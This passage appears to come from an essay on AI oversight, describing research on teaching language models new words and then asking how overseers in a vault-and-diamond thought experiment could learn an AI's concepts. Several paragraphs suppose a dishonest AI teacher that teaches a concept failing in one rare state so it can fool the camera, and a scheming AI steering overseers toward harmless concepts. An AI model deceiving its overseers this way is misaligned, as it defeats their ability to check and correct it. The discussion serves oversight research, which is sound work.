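People would have a better option if they could learn what the warnings were about. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and AI models should develop a shared vocabulary. A long description might convey any concept, but a word is easier to use and to combine with other words. Researchers once called part of a network a "sentiment neuron" because its activity roughly followed the sentiment of a text. A new word would remind them that the network's concept probably differs from the human one. A good new word is informative but general enough to use in many situations, and it names something people can learn with help.

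In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught such words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers. The researchers added one new list for a made-up word and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the new numbers on 2,100 examples that paired requests using the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with answers showing the intended concept.

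The seven concepts included short answers, flattering answers and wrong answers. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. For short answers, the model normally wrote about 43 sentences, while the examples of single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, reducing the model's answers to about two sentences.

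The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, although it had never seen a definition. To check its descriptions, they used what they call plug-in evaluation: they replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Summaries of Gemma's longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single synonym closed 39%. For a word that made Gemma say "like" more often, the new word closed 103% of the gap, but the description closed only 32%.

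Most of these are human concepts that the researchers chose, so the experiments mainly show that people can teach a model a word. One concept was closer to what overseers of the vault would need. It covered answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. People could define this property exactly but would find it hard to recognise by reading the answers. With the new word, about 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when Gemma was given five examples instead.

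A word can also be useful to someone who doesn't understand it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues report that the model handled combinations and negations of the new words quite well. If researchers could collect cases in which z occurred, they could perhaps train a word for z and ask for plans that avoid it. They would still have to check that the AI complied, and z might be something that protects the diamond.

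### Checking what the word means

In one experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that stood for single-sentence answers. A person would hardly guess that meaning, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), a follow-up paper, describes them as consistent for the model but making little sense to people.

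Plug-in evaluation can therefore confirm that a description has the right effect on a model without showing that a person who reads it has learned the concept. That requires a separate test. People could study the description and some examples, then sort new cases by whether z is present, and researchers could compare their answers with the activity of z inside the network. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had a similar check, because a solution counted only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

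Even passing this test doesn't rule out a dishonest teacher. Suppose an AI teaches people a concept that agrees with z in seven of the eight states of the vault, but doesn't apply in state 8, where the diamond is absent, the picture is inaccurate and z is true. If state 8 makes up one in 10,000 test cases, a random test of 500 cases has only about a 5% chance of including it. People would pass the test, believe they understood z, and later be told that z was absent when the AI was using z to fool the camera. They could deliberately test rare states, but only if they could create or recognise them. This is the same problem as with the human simulator, except that here the overseers learn the wrong rule.

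People can't rely on the AI's word alone to tell whether they have learned z. They need another way to locate z, such as changing the suspected part of the network and seeing whether the forecasts change as the taught concept implies. They could also compare the lessons of several AI teachers. Agreement between independent teachers would be good evidence, but teachers with similar training might make the same mistake or have the same reason to lie.

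Words can also change meaning without any dishonesty. Suppose the owner guards a bottle of moonshine when people call every clear liquid "water", and a robber will replace the moonshine with real water. The reporter has refined its vocabulary as it learned chemistry, so when the owner asks whether a bottle of water will still be there, it says yes. That answer is true in the reporter's language but misleading in the owner's. A reporter should therefore adopt a new meaning only when its listeners have learned it too.

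### More concepts than anyone can learn

Overseers will rarely have time to learn every concept they lack. AI-assisted science may take far more resources than training the predictor did, and a concept that a world champion can learn from four puzzles may be too hard for everyone else. Suppose an AI has 950 features that people lack, five of them matter for safety, and the overseers have time to learn 20. If they choose the 20 at random, they have about a 90% chance of learning none of the five.

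The overseers could ask the AI which concepts are most important. An honest AI might know, but a scheming one would suggest 20 harmless ones. An alarm lets the overseers choose without relying on the AI's advice. If it goes off for a plan that relies on 40 unfamiliar features, only one of them harmful, then learning 20 of them at random gives the overseers an even chance of learning the harmful one.

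They could also divide the work, so that each specialist learns a few concepts and the owner relies on the specialists. People already do this with doctors and engineers. But if z is harmful only in combination with another feature, and different specialists study the two, each could honestly report finding nothing wrong.
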